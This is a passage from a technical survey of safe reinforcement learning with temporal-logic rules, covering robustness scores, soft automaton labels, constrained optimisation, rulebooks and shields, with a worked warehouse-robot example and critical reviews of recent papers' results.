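Here δ is a smooth approximation of the gap between the largest and smallest scores, and erf is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 for positive inputs. With their setting of μ = 0.3, the robot's run scores about +0.46, even though the robot broke the clearance rule. Raising μ can't make the score negative, because even the largest possible penalty leaves it at 0.30.

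They argue that a reward only has to steer the agent towards better behaviour, and they use the exact minimum to check safety after training. This approach is reasonable as long as nobody treats the training score as evidence that the agent satisfies the specification.

They trained six simulated robots with each of five semantics and tested every controller in 100 runs. The table gives the mean distance each robot covered, in metres.

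| Robot | Exact minimum | Arithmetic-geometric | Log-sum-exp | Varnai and Dimarogonas | Singh and Saha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 307.7 | 406.3 | 111.9 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 17.3 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 40.0 | 0.3 | 38.6 | 85.0 |
| Walker | 8.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −4.5 | 18.7 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 18.4 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 26.8 |

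The new semantics produced the fastest robot every time. With these semantics, the five robots that had a safety rule each obeyed it in 99 or 100 of 100 runs. The exact minimum did equally well on safety, so the advantage of the new semantics over it is speed.

The formulas require little speed. Hopper, for instance, only has to exceed 0.5 metres per second at some point in each 15-step window. Extra speed keeps raising an average, but it raises the minimum only while speed is the weakest part of the formula. The benchmarks' designers wanted faster robots, but the faster robots don't satisfy the formulas better. Walker, the two-legged robot, had an average exact margin of 0.59 under the new semantics and 0.71 under the minimum.

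The comparison with log-sum-exp isn't very informative. Singh and Saha ran it at b = 1, where an "always" over 20 steps can lower the score by 3.0, far more than most of the safety margins. They also say that log-sum-exp stays between its smallest and largest inputs and suffers from shadowing, but the score of −1.13 and the spread of gradient calculated above contradict both claims. Finally, they tuned their own two parameters on these robots but took the competitors' settings from earlier papers.

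### Soft labels

Automaton rewards are hard to differentiate because the robot's label changes abruptly at the edge of a zone, and the automaton changes state with it. Moving the robot one centimetre closer to the charger usually changes neither the label nor the reward.

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, by Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, keeps the automaton but gives it graded labels. The construction has four parts:

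- Every basic fact is an inequality of the form g > 0. The software gives it the probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which is 0.5 at the boundary and approaches 0 or 1 on either side.
- The probability of a complete label is the product of the probabilities that each fact in it is true and each other fact is false.
- The software stores a probability for every automaton state. At each step, it moves probability between states according to the probabilities of the labels that cause each transition.
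- The reward is 1 − β times the total probability of the accepting states. The discount is a mixture of β for the accepting states and γ for the others. (β is the smaller of the two discount factors in the earlier automaton reward.)

The automaton's optional jumps also become probabilities, so the whole calculation is differentiable.

Suppose the warehouse robot is in the "waiting" state, far from the charger and 3 centimetres outside the hazard zone, with g measured in centimetres. The software assigns a probability of 4.7% to "in the hazard zone", so the automaton becomes 95.3% "waiting" and 4.7% "failed". At 4 centimetres, the "failed" share would be 1.8%. The learner can use this difference to learn to steer away, whereas an exact label would be the same at both distances.

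These probabilities don't describe real uncertainty, since the simulator records the robot's exact position. They also accumulate, so after ten steps at 3 centimetres the automaton's "failed" state has a probability of 38%, although the robot has never entered the zone.

The method needs a differentiable simulator, which computes both the later states and how small changes in an action affect them. Gradients through long simulations tend to explode or vanish, so the learning algorithms divide each run into short segments and use a learned estimate for what follows. This works because the automaton's probabilities summarise the relevant past, whereas a robustness score may depend on the whole history. For a four-legged robot described by 37 numbers, 1,024 steps of history would require storing about 38,000 numbers.

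### The gap between exact and soft returns

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin give a bound on how far the soft return of a run can be from the exact one:

1 / (1 + (1 − β)/(1 − p)^k)

Here k is the number of basic facts, and p is the probability that the software assigns to a true fact at a chosen distance from its boundary. Sharper labels bring p closer to 1 and shrink the bound. For fixed labels, the bound rises towards 1 as β approaches 1, and a bound of 1 guarantees nothing because returns lie between 0 and 1. But β has to approach 1 for the exact return to match the probability of satisfying the formula.

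The bound also seems wrong for rules with a "failed" state. Its proof counts an error only if all k facts are wrong at the same step, but one wrong fact can be enough. Suppose β = 0.99 and the robot sits on the charger for ever, 3 centimetres inside the charging area and 3 centimetres outside the hazard zone. Its exact return is 1. In the soft automaton, 4.7% of the remaining probability moves to "failed" at every step, so the soft return is at most about 0.20. The gap is therefore at least about 0.80, but the bound is 0.18.

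The gap for β = 0.99 is less than 0.01 at 10 centimetres from both boundaries. Raising β to 0.99999 without sharpening the labels widens the gap to at least 0.78. Soft labels can therefore be accurate, but only if the designer sharpens them as β increases.

For LTL to be correct, the probabilities must reach exactly 0 and 1 beyond some distance. The paper relies on numerical rounding to achieve this, according to a footnote. In an appendix, the team suggests a clipped straight line, which would reach 0 and 1 by design, but they hadn't tested it. Steeper labels also provide almost no gradient far from a boundary, so a robot two metres from the charger would learn practically nothing from the label itself.

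### Results in simulation

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin tested the method on a cart with a pole and on robots with one, two and four legs. The legged robots had to keep their bodies above a critical height, keep returning to a safer height, and at some point speed up and then stop. They trained policies with two algorithms that use simulator gradients, SHAC and AHAC, and two that don't, PPO and SAC. Each algorithm had five training runs of up to 100 million steps.

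On the cart, the gradient-based algorithms reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps, while all five SAC runs and one PPO run earned no meaningful reward even after 100 million. On the one-legged robot, the gradient-based algorithms passed 0.8 within 20 million steps, while PPO needed the full 100 million. On the two-legged robot, the gradient-based algorithms exceeded 0.9, PPO converged to a worse policy, and SAC failed.

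These comparisons alone don't show that soft labels are responsible, because SHAC and AHAC also had access to the simulator's gradients. When both were trained with exact labels, their performance dropped sharply, mostly below that of PPO and SAC, and they learned no reasonable policy for the two-legged or four-legged robot. PPO and SAC each performed as well with exact rewards as with soft ones. Soft labels thus seem to help because they let the gradient through, and they offer little to algorithms that don't use it.

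All reported returns are soft returns, which the paper uses as a proxy for the probability of satisfying the formula. The paper doesn't report how often the trained robots dropped below the critical height. A return above 0.9 is evidence of successful learning, but a safety assessment would need to count violations using the exact labels.

### Learning from recorded runs

Differentiable automata can also guide an agent that learns only from recorded data. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses them with transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The network learns to continue recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards. Ordinary training teaches it to imitate the data, whether or not the recorded behaviour was safe.

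Their method adds a second term to the training loss:

loss = α · (logic loss) + (1 − α) · (imitation loss)

To compute the logic loss, the network samples several trajectories using Gumbel-Softmax, which picks nearly definite symbols but keeps the choice differentiable. An automaton in matrix form then calculates the probability that each trajectory satisfies the LTLf formula. The logic loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability, so it is 0 if every trajectory is certain to comply.

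Ansarifard and colleagues tried this on a grid world with bombs and goals, using two kinds of transformer. A Trajectory Transformer predicts both states and actions, while a Decision Transformer predicts only actions and so also needs a learned model of how the world responds. The table compares ordinary training (α = 0) with the best value of α for each rule.

| Transformer and rule | Satisfied the rule | Hit a bomb | Reached a goal |
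|---|---|---|---|
| Decision, "never a bomb" | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 50% |
| Decision, "never a bomb, eventually a goal" | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 100% |
| Trajectory, "never a bomb" | 35% → 50% | 65% → 47% | 2% → 3% |
| Trajectory, "never a bomb, eventually a goal" | 2% → 5% | 65% → 65% | 2% → 5% |

The perfect scores for the Decision Transformer come from very few training runs. The paper gives the number of random seeds as three in one place but refers to "both seeds" in another. The results also varied a lot with α. For the combined rule, the Decision Transformer was reliable only when α was at least 0.6, while the Trajectory Transformer did best at 0.1. Even with the best α, the Trajectory Transformer hit a bomb in almost half of its runs under a rule that forbids hitting any. The logic loss penalizes violations during training, but the method does not block unsafe actions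 when the agent runs.

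## What happens when rules conflict with the task or with each other?

The warehouse robot's shortest route to the packing station may run through the hazard zone, so the designer has to decide whether a faster delivery can ever justify breaking the rule. A harder conflict arises when no policy can satisfy the rules, for instance because a fallen pallet blocks the only way to the charger.

A shield blocks the forbidden move, regardless of how that affects the task. Softer methods give the robot a budget for violations, let it break a rule that it can't satisfy, or rank the rules and the task by importance.

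### A budget for violations

Formally, the agent in a constrained MDP looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost, and d is the budget. If each entry into the hazard zone costs 1 and the budget is again 0.01 per episode, 100 robots that each complete 10,000 episodes may enter the zone 10,000 times across their million episodes. The budget also doesn't limit how the entries are spread, so one episode in every 10,000 could contain 100 of them.

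The usual training method turns the budget into a price. It maximises the Lagrangian,

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost (not a discount rate, as it was in discounted LTL). Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ − d))

Ĵ is the average cost the agent has just incurred, and α is a step size. The penalty weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

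Suppose a shortcut earns the robot 10 points per episode and takes it through the zone once, while a detour earns 8 points and avoids the zone. The shortcut scores higher as long as the penalty per visit to the zone is below 2. If the penalty starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the robot drives through the zone in every episode until the penalty passes 2, which takes 21 updates. From then on, each update on the detour lowers the penalty by 0.001 and each update on the shortcut raises it by 0.099, so the robot takes the shortcut in about one update in 100. This meets the budget on average over training, but the final policy takes either the detour every time or the shortcut every time.

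The best policy in this constrained MDP takes the shortcut at random in 1% of episodes and earns 8.02 points. If breaking the rule increases reward, an optimal agent uses its whole budget. Setting the budget to 0 would remove this incentive, since the expected cost is 0 only if the robot has no chance of entering the zone. But no number of episodes without a violation can show that the expected cost is exactly 0, and the penalty for violations could then only rise.

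### PPO-LTL

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this method to temporal rules. Their algorithm, PPO-LTL, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy. It works as follows:

- Software translates each rule into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and runs it alongside the agent.
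- When an automaton makes a transition that signals a violation, a monitor adds a cost, weighted by the importance of the rule. A rule such as "eventually reach the goal" keeps adding cost until the agent gets there.
- PPO estimates how much better than average each action was for the reward and how much worse it was for each rule's cost. It multiplies the cost estimates by their current prices, subtracts them from the reward estimate, and shifts the policy towards actions with a high result.
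- After each policy update, the price for a rule rises if its measured cost was above the limit and falls if it was below.

For the warehouse robot, the penalty might be 1 for the transition into "failed" and 0.001 for each step in "waiting". The designer also has to decide how to treat violations after the first, because the automaton never leaves "failed". If only the transition into that state is penalized, later violations in the same episode add no penalty.

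Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter and a looser version in Zones, a simulated world where a robot moves among coloured areas under rules such as "avoid blue until green", and in CARLA, a driving simulator. The baselines include PPO with no rules, PPO with a mask that replaces imminently unsafe actions with fixed ones such as hard braking, and PPO-Lagrangian, which has a cost budget but no automaton. TIRL-PPO and TIRL-SAC are two other safe-learning methods.

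| Method | Zones: reward | Zones: wall hits | CARLA: collision rate | CARLA: route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 | 3.7% | 0.262 | 1.3% |
| PPO with mask | 10.14 | 6.0% | 0.408 | 1.0% |
| PPO with shield | 15.92 | 12.0% | 0.267 | 7.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.233 | 7.7% |
| TIRL-PPO | – | – | 0.173 | 8.3% |
| TIRL-SAC | – | – | 0.336 | 2.7% |
| PPO-LTL, stricter | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.143 | 7.7% |
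| PPO-LTL, looser | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.170 | 23.6% |

In Zones, plain PPO hit walls least often, but with three training runs per method, the difference from PPO-LTL is well within the noise. Wall hits are also a poor measure of compliance with rules like "avoid blue until green". Zhang and colleagues report a violation cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian but no matching figure for PPO-LTL, so the comparison doesn't show how much the automata helped.

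In CARLA, the stricter version had the lowest collision rate, 45% below plain PPO, and the looser version got furthest along its route. But the standard deviation of the collision rate was about 0.11 for both plain PPO and the stricter version, nearly as large as the difference between their rates. A separate count of collisions was much higher for the stricter version (154.3) than for plain PPO (8.0), and the paper doesn't reconcile the two measures. The stricter version also had an average cost of 0.25 against a limit of 0.02. If both figures use the same units, its cost was more than ten times the limit.

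An ablation further weakens the case for the temporal rules. With no temporal rules and only a loose limit on collisions, the agent completed 26.9% of the route with a collision rate of 0.193. Both results are close to those of the looser PPO-LTL, though route completion varied enormously between runs.

The paper's theorem bounds how far training is, on average, from a point where small changes to the policy and the penalty weight stop helping. For the penalty weight, the bound includes a term of the same order as the largest possible budget overrun, and more training doesn't shrink it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the final policy is within budget. Even a policy within budget is guaranteed to meet it only on average, and discounting means late violations barely count towards that average.

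### Limiting the worst moment

A sum of costs is an awkward measure for a rule like G ¬h, which a single violation breaks. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, NeurIPS 2025) instead constrains the worst moment of a run.

The ACQL method derives its safety conditions from the automaton. For each automaton state, it finds the transitions to states from which the automaton can never accept, and the agent must avoid triggering them. The safety condition can change during a task. For example, under "avoid h until you reach c", the robot no longer has to avoid h once it has reached c, the charger.

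At every step, the agent receives the robustness score of the current condition. One neural network estimates the expected lowest score from that step on, and another estimates the expected return. The agent picks the action with the highest estimated return among those whose expected lowest score is above 0. Because the boundary is always 0, nobody has to choose a budget. To cope with sparse rewards, ACQL also uses hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful one at reaching wherever the agent ended up.

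The safety network learns from the target

γ_c · min(c, Q′) + (1 − γ_c) · c

where c is the current score, Q′ is the estimate for the next step, and γ_c rises towards 1 during training. The robot's earlier five-step run, with margins of 1.5, 0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 metres, shows why it has to. With γ_c = 1, the target for step 1 is −0.2, which correctly signals the violation at step 3. With γ_c = 0.9, it is +0.04, so step 1 would pass as safe.

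Manganaris and colleagues prove that in a finite world both estimates converge to the correct values if the learning rates shrink at suitable speeds. They conclude that the final policy never breaks the safety rule if that is possible. This seems right for a world without randomness, but otherwise the expected lowest score can be positive even if some runs violate the rule. If the lowest score is 0.5 metres in 90% of runs and −1 metre in the other 10%, its expected value is 0.35 metres. The policy meets the constraint although one run in ten breaks the rule, so in a random world this guarantee also applies to an average.

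The tests of ACQL used a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant", with five training runs of 5 million steps for each task. One baseline, the Logical Options Framework (LOF), trains a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts a large penalty for every unsafe step. The other, CRM-RS, gives shaped rewards for progress through an automaton and ends the episode when the agent breaks a rule. The table gives success rates on the tasks with a forbidden region, in the order point mass, quadcopter, ant.

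| Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, never enter the region | 100%, 95%, 85% | 0%, 15%, 8.8% | 3.8%, 2.5%, 3.8% |
| Avoid the region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60%, 97.5%, 87.5% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 2.5%, 0%, 0% |
| Keep visiting two goals, never enter the region | 62.5%, 82.5%, 77.5% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

ACQL clearly did best, and the gap comes from the safety rules. On the two tasks without a forbidden region, LOF succeeded in 76% to 100% of episodes and sometimes beat ACQL. But ACQL was far from reliable on the last task, which has the same form as the warehouse rule, even though a single safe loop counted as success. Its 60% success rate for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which is what three perfect training runs and two complete failures would produce. The success rates also count both unsafe episodes and missed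 goals as failures, so they don't give the rate of violations.

When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the worst moment with a discounted sum of costs, success on the safety tasks fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even though they tried four budgets. Removing hindsight replay lowered success across the tasks from 91.5% to 12.9%. They also trained a policy for a robotic arm that had to reach three points in a cabinet without touching the wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials and then ran successfully on the real arm. Sixteen successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 17% (at 95% confidence).

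### Breaking a rule that cannot be satisfied

Budgets and worst-case scores depend on some acceptable policy existing. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot that must keep visiting two places, one of which is surrounded by obstacles. Every policy fails this task, so under exact LTL a robot that keeps visiting the accessible place does no better than one that never moves.

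They solve this with a relaxed product MDP, in which the agent chooses both its physical move and the label that the automaton reads. If pallets block the packing station, the robot can stay on the open floor and give the automaton the label "at the packing station". The automaton then advances, and the robot can earn its next reward for charging.

A false label carries a penalty that depends on how many basic facts would have to change for the true label to allow the same transition. Labelling the open floor as the packing station changes one fact, so the penalty is 1, while a true label has no penalty. Labels can be random in this model because obstacles may come and go, so the penalty also includes the probability of the label. The agent maximises a return that combines rewards for accepting states with the discounted sum of these penalties.

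The agent can always supply a suitable label, so the relaxed product always contains a way to keep visiting accepting states. Cai and colleagues prove that maximising the return yields a policy that satisfies the relaxed acceptance condition as its first priority and reduces the expected violation cost as its second. The journal version, Cai, Zhou and colleagues' *Reinforcement learning with soft temporal logic constraints using limit-deterministic generalized Büchi automaton* (2025), keeps these two priorities and also reports good results in simulations and experiments.

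Meeting the first priority doesn't guarantee that the robot satisfies the original formula, because the automaton accepts labels that the agent made up. Only the violation cost, averaged over runs, measures how far the robot's real behaviour departs from the formula. A cost of exactly 0 means the robot satisfies the original formula, but a higher cost doesn't show which part the robot broke.

This matters when one part of the rule is a safety requirement. Suppose the charger lies on the far side of a hazard zone one step wide, and the rule is G ¬h ∧ GF c. The robot can stay out of the zone and falsely report a charger visit, with a penalty of 1 each time. Or it can cross the zone once, report the crossing as open floor, and stay on the charger forever, with a total penalty of 1. If accepting visits have to be frequent, crossing has the lower total penalty. The method would then choose the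 safety violation, because the penalty weights every fact equally. To prevent this, a designer has to give h a much larger weight or keep "never h" out of the relaxation.

### Rule first, reward second

Another approach ranks satisfying the formula strictly above reward. Shah and colleagues, whose cycle experience replay rewards progress around the automaton's accepting cycles, define the best policy as the one with the highest reward among all policies most likely to satisfy the formula. A robot may therefore choose the faster of two equally safe routes, but not a slightly riskier one, however much time it saves.

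Standard learning algorithms need a single number to maximise, so Shah and colleagues use R + λV. R is the discounted task reward, and V is a discounted count of visits to accepting states, which stands in for the probability of satisfaction. They prove that the weighted sum respects the ranking if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards for one step, and ε is the gap in V between the best policies and all others. Breaking the rule can raise the total task reward by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), but it lowers V by more than ε. If λ times ε exceeds that maximum increase, breaking the rule never gives a net gain.

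For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a gap of 0.01, λ must exceed 10,000. In practice nobody knows the gap, and there may not be one, because a robot that takes the riskier route once in a million trips has almost the same V as one that never does. Shah and colleagues say the gap is sufficient but not necessary for their result, and they treat λ as a setting to tune.

One experiment shows the effect of λ in a flat world where the agent must keep visiting red, green and yellow regions, must never enter blue ones, and can collect bonuses in purple ones.

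| Weight λ | Accepting visits per run | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

When the weight rises from 200 to 300, the agent switches from ignoring the formula to following it and loses almost half its bonuses. Raising the weight from 300 to 400 changes much less, as we would expect from a ranking.

A large weight isn't enough if the agent never discovers how to earn the logic reward. In this world and in two simulated robot tasks, agents trained with an earlier method that rewards only accepting visits made none when they also received the task reward, even at the method's best weight. Agents trained with cycle experience replay averaged 1.8 to 2.6 visits. The guarantee here is that the policy's probability of satisfying the formula is close to the highest achievable. As with Hasanbeig and colleagues' method, this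 guarantee covers the optimal policy, not the trained network.

### Ranking many rules

A real robot has more than one rule and one reward. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) proposed ranking all of them in a "rulebook". Each rule is a function that measures how much a behaviour violates it, with 0 meaning full compliance. A rule can represent a safety requirement, a traffic law or a preference such as comfort. Two rules may be ranked one above the other, ranked equally or left incomparable. Behaviour x is at least as good as behaviour y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less.

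Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli developed the idea further in a 2026 journal paper. According to Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, Wongpiromsarn objects to a single weighted score because it allows safety to be traded off against other goals. She also objects to dividing rules into "hard" and "soft" because this gives no guidance when a robot must act but can't satisfy all the hard rules.

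Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, describes a case where weighting rules and ranking them can lead to different choices. A self-driving car travels at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody steps out regardless of what the car does. Others may take a slowing car as an invitation to cross, so the chance is one in 100 if the car slows gently and about one in 50 if it brakes hard. Either braking hard or moving one metre sideways avoids a collision.

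The table gives the degree of violation for each option. Collision severity is the square of the impact speed, averaged over the possible pedestrian behaviours. The last column is the equally weighted sum of the row.

| Option | Collision | Lane-keeping | Traffic flow | Comfort | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.225 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1.75 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 3.52 |
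| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 | 27.25 |
| Move sideways | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the rules have equal weights, the car keeps going, with a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian at full speed. Wongpiromsarn's rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, lane-keeping second, and traffic flow and comfort last. If any expected collision counts as a violation, the car can only brake hard or move sideways, and it brakes hard because of the lane-keeping rule.

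A designer could find weights that also select hard braking. With the other two weights left at 1, lane-keeping would need a weight above 27.25 and collisions a weight above 121. But these thresholds apply only to this situation. If the chance of somebody stepping out regardless were one in 100,000, the collision weight would have to exceed 12,000, while the ranking would not have to change.

The ranking has the opposite weakness. The car would brake hard for a one-in-a-billion risk of collision, since no amount of discomfort or delay can outweigh a collision. Wongpiromsarn therefore gives each rule a threshold below which its risk counts as 0, so the difficult judgement is now how to set the thresholds rather than the weights. With a threshold of 0.3 for expected collision severity, continuing counts as safe and becomes the best option because it breaks no other rule.

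The designer also has to choose how to measure risk, which determines the kind of guarantee. An expected value limits an average. A quantile can limit a probability. For example, if the car is allowed a collision risk of one in 1,000, it keeps going. A worst-case measure covers every scenario in the model but ignores how likely each one is. If the limit on worst-case severity is between 175 and 225, the car slows gently. This makes it ten times as likely to hit somebody as keeping going would, but the measure reflects only the slower impact, not the higher chance of a collision.

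All three guarantees depend on the scenarios and probabilities in the model, which here omits the driver behind, who might hit a braking car. The method only compares trajectories that another program has proposed, and doesn't train a policy. Wongpiromsarn proves that these comparisons can't be circular, and that any option that does better than an optimal one on some rule must have a chance of doing worse on another rule that doesn't rank lower.

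A rulebook doesn't have to rank every rule against every other. In an example Slutsky gives in Iowa State University's article, the law could put "avoid harming humans or property" at the top and let manufacturers decide whether staying in lane matters more than keeping away from the kerb. If the ranking leaves two rules incomparable, several options may be optimal, and the manufacturer still needs another way to choose among those options.

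## How can a rule be enforced at every step of training?

Penalties and budgets can teach a robot to avoid the hazard zone only after it has entered the zone. Until then, its experience contains no penalty, so a move that leads into the zone looks no worse than any other. If such a move ends in the zone once in 100 tries, the robot has to make it about 300 times to have a 95% chance of entering at least once, and in 300 tries it would enter the zone three times on average. A Lagrangian penalty has the same weakness, because its weight increases only after violations.

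Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, call this kind of training "soft safety". Here "soft" has yet another meaning, which is that the agent should avoid unsafe states but may still visit them. A robot that must not enter an unsafe state even once needs knowledge of the danger from a source other than its own experience. A shield is the best-known way to supply that knowledge.

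### A shield for a short corridor

A shield sits between the agent and the world. It lets an action through only if the agent can still keep the safety rule whatever the world does next.

Suppose a corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Cell 0 is the hazard zone, h, and cell 5 contains the charger, c. At each step the robot can move one cell towards the hazard, stay, or move one cell away from it. Oil covers cells 1 and 2, where the robot may slide one cell towards the hazard whatever it tries to do. On the dry cells, 3 to 5, it moves as intended.

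We can derive a shield for G ¬h in four steps:

- Translate the formula into an automaton. This one has two states, "safe" until the first label containing h and "failed" from then on.
- Write an abstract model of the world. It lists the cells that each action could lead to, without probabilities, and leaves out anything irrelevant to the rule, such as the robot's load.
- Combine the two, as in a product MDP. Only the pairs in which the automaton is still "safe" matter, and these correspond to cells 1 to 5.
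- Treat the result as a game against an opponent who decides when the robot slides. Starting with cells 1 to 5, repeatedly remove every cell in which each action could take the robot outside the remaining set.

The first round removes cell 1, because the robot may slide from there into the hazard zone whatever it does. The second round removes cell 2, because the robot may slide from there to cell 1. Cell 3 remains because the robot can stay there or move away, and cells 4 and 5 remain too. Cells 3 to 5 are the "winning region", the states from which the robot can stay safe forever.

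The finished shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. Within that region, it therefore blocks only moving towards the hazard from cell 3. A robot in cell 2 can't reach the hazard zone in one step, but two slides in a row would take it there, so the shield has to act before the first slide.

Other rules make more use of the automaton's memory. In an example from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a controller opens and closes the valve that fills a water tank. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. The automaton tracks this delay. The resulting game has 602 states. Its shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in while nothing flows out, so opening the valve at 94 litres could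 bring the tank to 100 before the controller is allowed to close it again.

### What the founding paper proved and tested

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues presented this method at the AAAI conference in 2018, adapting earlier work on shields for other reactive systems. They prove that the shield is correct and that it interferes minimally. It is correct because the agent starts in the winning region, every allowed action keeps it there, and every state in the region has at least one allowed action. The agent therefore never breaks the rule and never runs out of moves. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some world that fits the abstract model, the action carries a non-zero risk of a later violation however the agent behaves afterwards.

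Both properties hold only relative to the abstract model. If a cleaner has removed the oil, the shield still keeps the robot out of cells 1 and 2, so any parcels there stay where they are. If the oil has spread to cell 3 and nobody has updated the model, the shield lets the robot wait in a cell from which it may slide into the hazard zone.

The shield also stops blocking actions once something happens that the model rules out, such as the robot sliding on a cell modelled as dry. The safety proof only has to cover worlds that fit the model, so after a mismatch the game counts as won and every action counts as safe. A designer who wants the robot to halt in that case has to add that behaviour separately.

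A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses, by replacing an unsafe action with a safe one. A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy that was trained without a shield, but if it is used during training, the rejected action has to be assigned a reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving it a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. If it gets the replacement's reward, the corridor robot may learn that driving towards the hazard from cell 3 is acceptable, because the shield always replaces that action with a harmless one. A penalty discourages such choices but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

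Shields were tested in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. In the grid worlds, only unshielded agents incurred negative rewards. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. In Seaquest, the shield enforced both safety rules without changing the score. In the water tank, the shielded agent reached the best policy much sooner. The shield's setup also affected the reward. In the larger grid, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions for the shield to choose from and received no penalty when the shield corrected it.

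Computing the shields took 2 seconds or less for the grids, the car and the tank. The abstract models of the grid worlds were exact, so the grid-world tests don't show how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

### Shields that accept some risk

If oil covered the whole corridor, the removal procedure would remove every cell. The opponent could make the robot slide at every step, so no shield could guarantee safety, even if slides were very rare. A probabilistic shield uses the actual probabilities instead.

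*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If a state has no such action, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

Suppose that in the original corridor the robot slides with probability 0.1 at each step on oil. The safest behaviour on oil is to drive away from the hazard. If r₁ and r₂ are the risks of doing so from cells 1 and 2, then

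r₁ = 0.1 + 0.9r₂ and r₂ = 0.1r₁

which gives r₁ ≈ 0.110 and r₂ ≈ 0.011. The other risks follow from these two:

| Robot's cell | Move towards hazard | Stay | Move away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 19.9% | 11.0% |

With δ = 1%, the shield keeps the robot out of the oil, as the worst-case shield does. With δ = 5%, it lets the robot enter cell 2 and stay there. If the robot slides to cell 1, no action meets the threshold, so the shield makes it drive away.

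Pranger and Könighofer say that the shield provably enforces the threshold, but the threshold applies to one decision at a time. A robot that enters cell 2 and drives straight out has a 1.1% chance of ending up in the hazard zone, and over 100 such trips the chance rises to 67%. A robot that always chooses to stay in cell 2 will eventually enter the zone with probability 1, although the 5% shield allows each choice. A developer who wants to limit the risk over a whole training run therefore has to calculate that risk separately.

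Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in a grid world where an agent must cross slippery tiles beside lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In a second grid world, an adversary patrols the floor, and a worst-case shield kept the agent away from it. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and its reward stayed low. The results are averages over five runs in small worlds whose models the software generated automatically.

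For most other environments, somebody has to write the model. Pranger and Könighofer give this as one of two reasons why few reinforcement learning researchers use shields. The other is poor tool support, which their new Python library is meant to fix. The library still has to list every state of the abstract model explicitly, so it can handle only small models.

### When nobody has written a model

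Hasanbeig and colleagues propose "safe padding" for an agent that starts with limited knowledge of its dynamics and can observe danger only nearby. The padding is the set of states and actions that the agent currently considers safe, and it grows as the agent becomes more confident about how the world responds. They compare this to a trainee helicopter pilot, who lifts off slightly, lands again, and hovers a little longer each time. The task is an LTL formula with an automaton-based reward, which directs the agent towards the goal while the padding restricts its exploration.

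A corridor robot might start by keeping to cells 4 and 5, then add cell 3 after many moves without sliding. This requires much less prior knowledge than a shield for the whole corridor, but the evidence for adding a cell is statistical, so a small risk can go undetected. The robot also learns little about oily cells from moving on dry ones unless it can see the oil.

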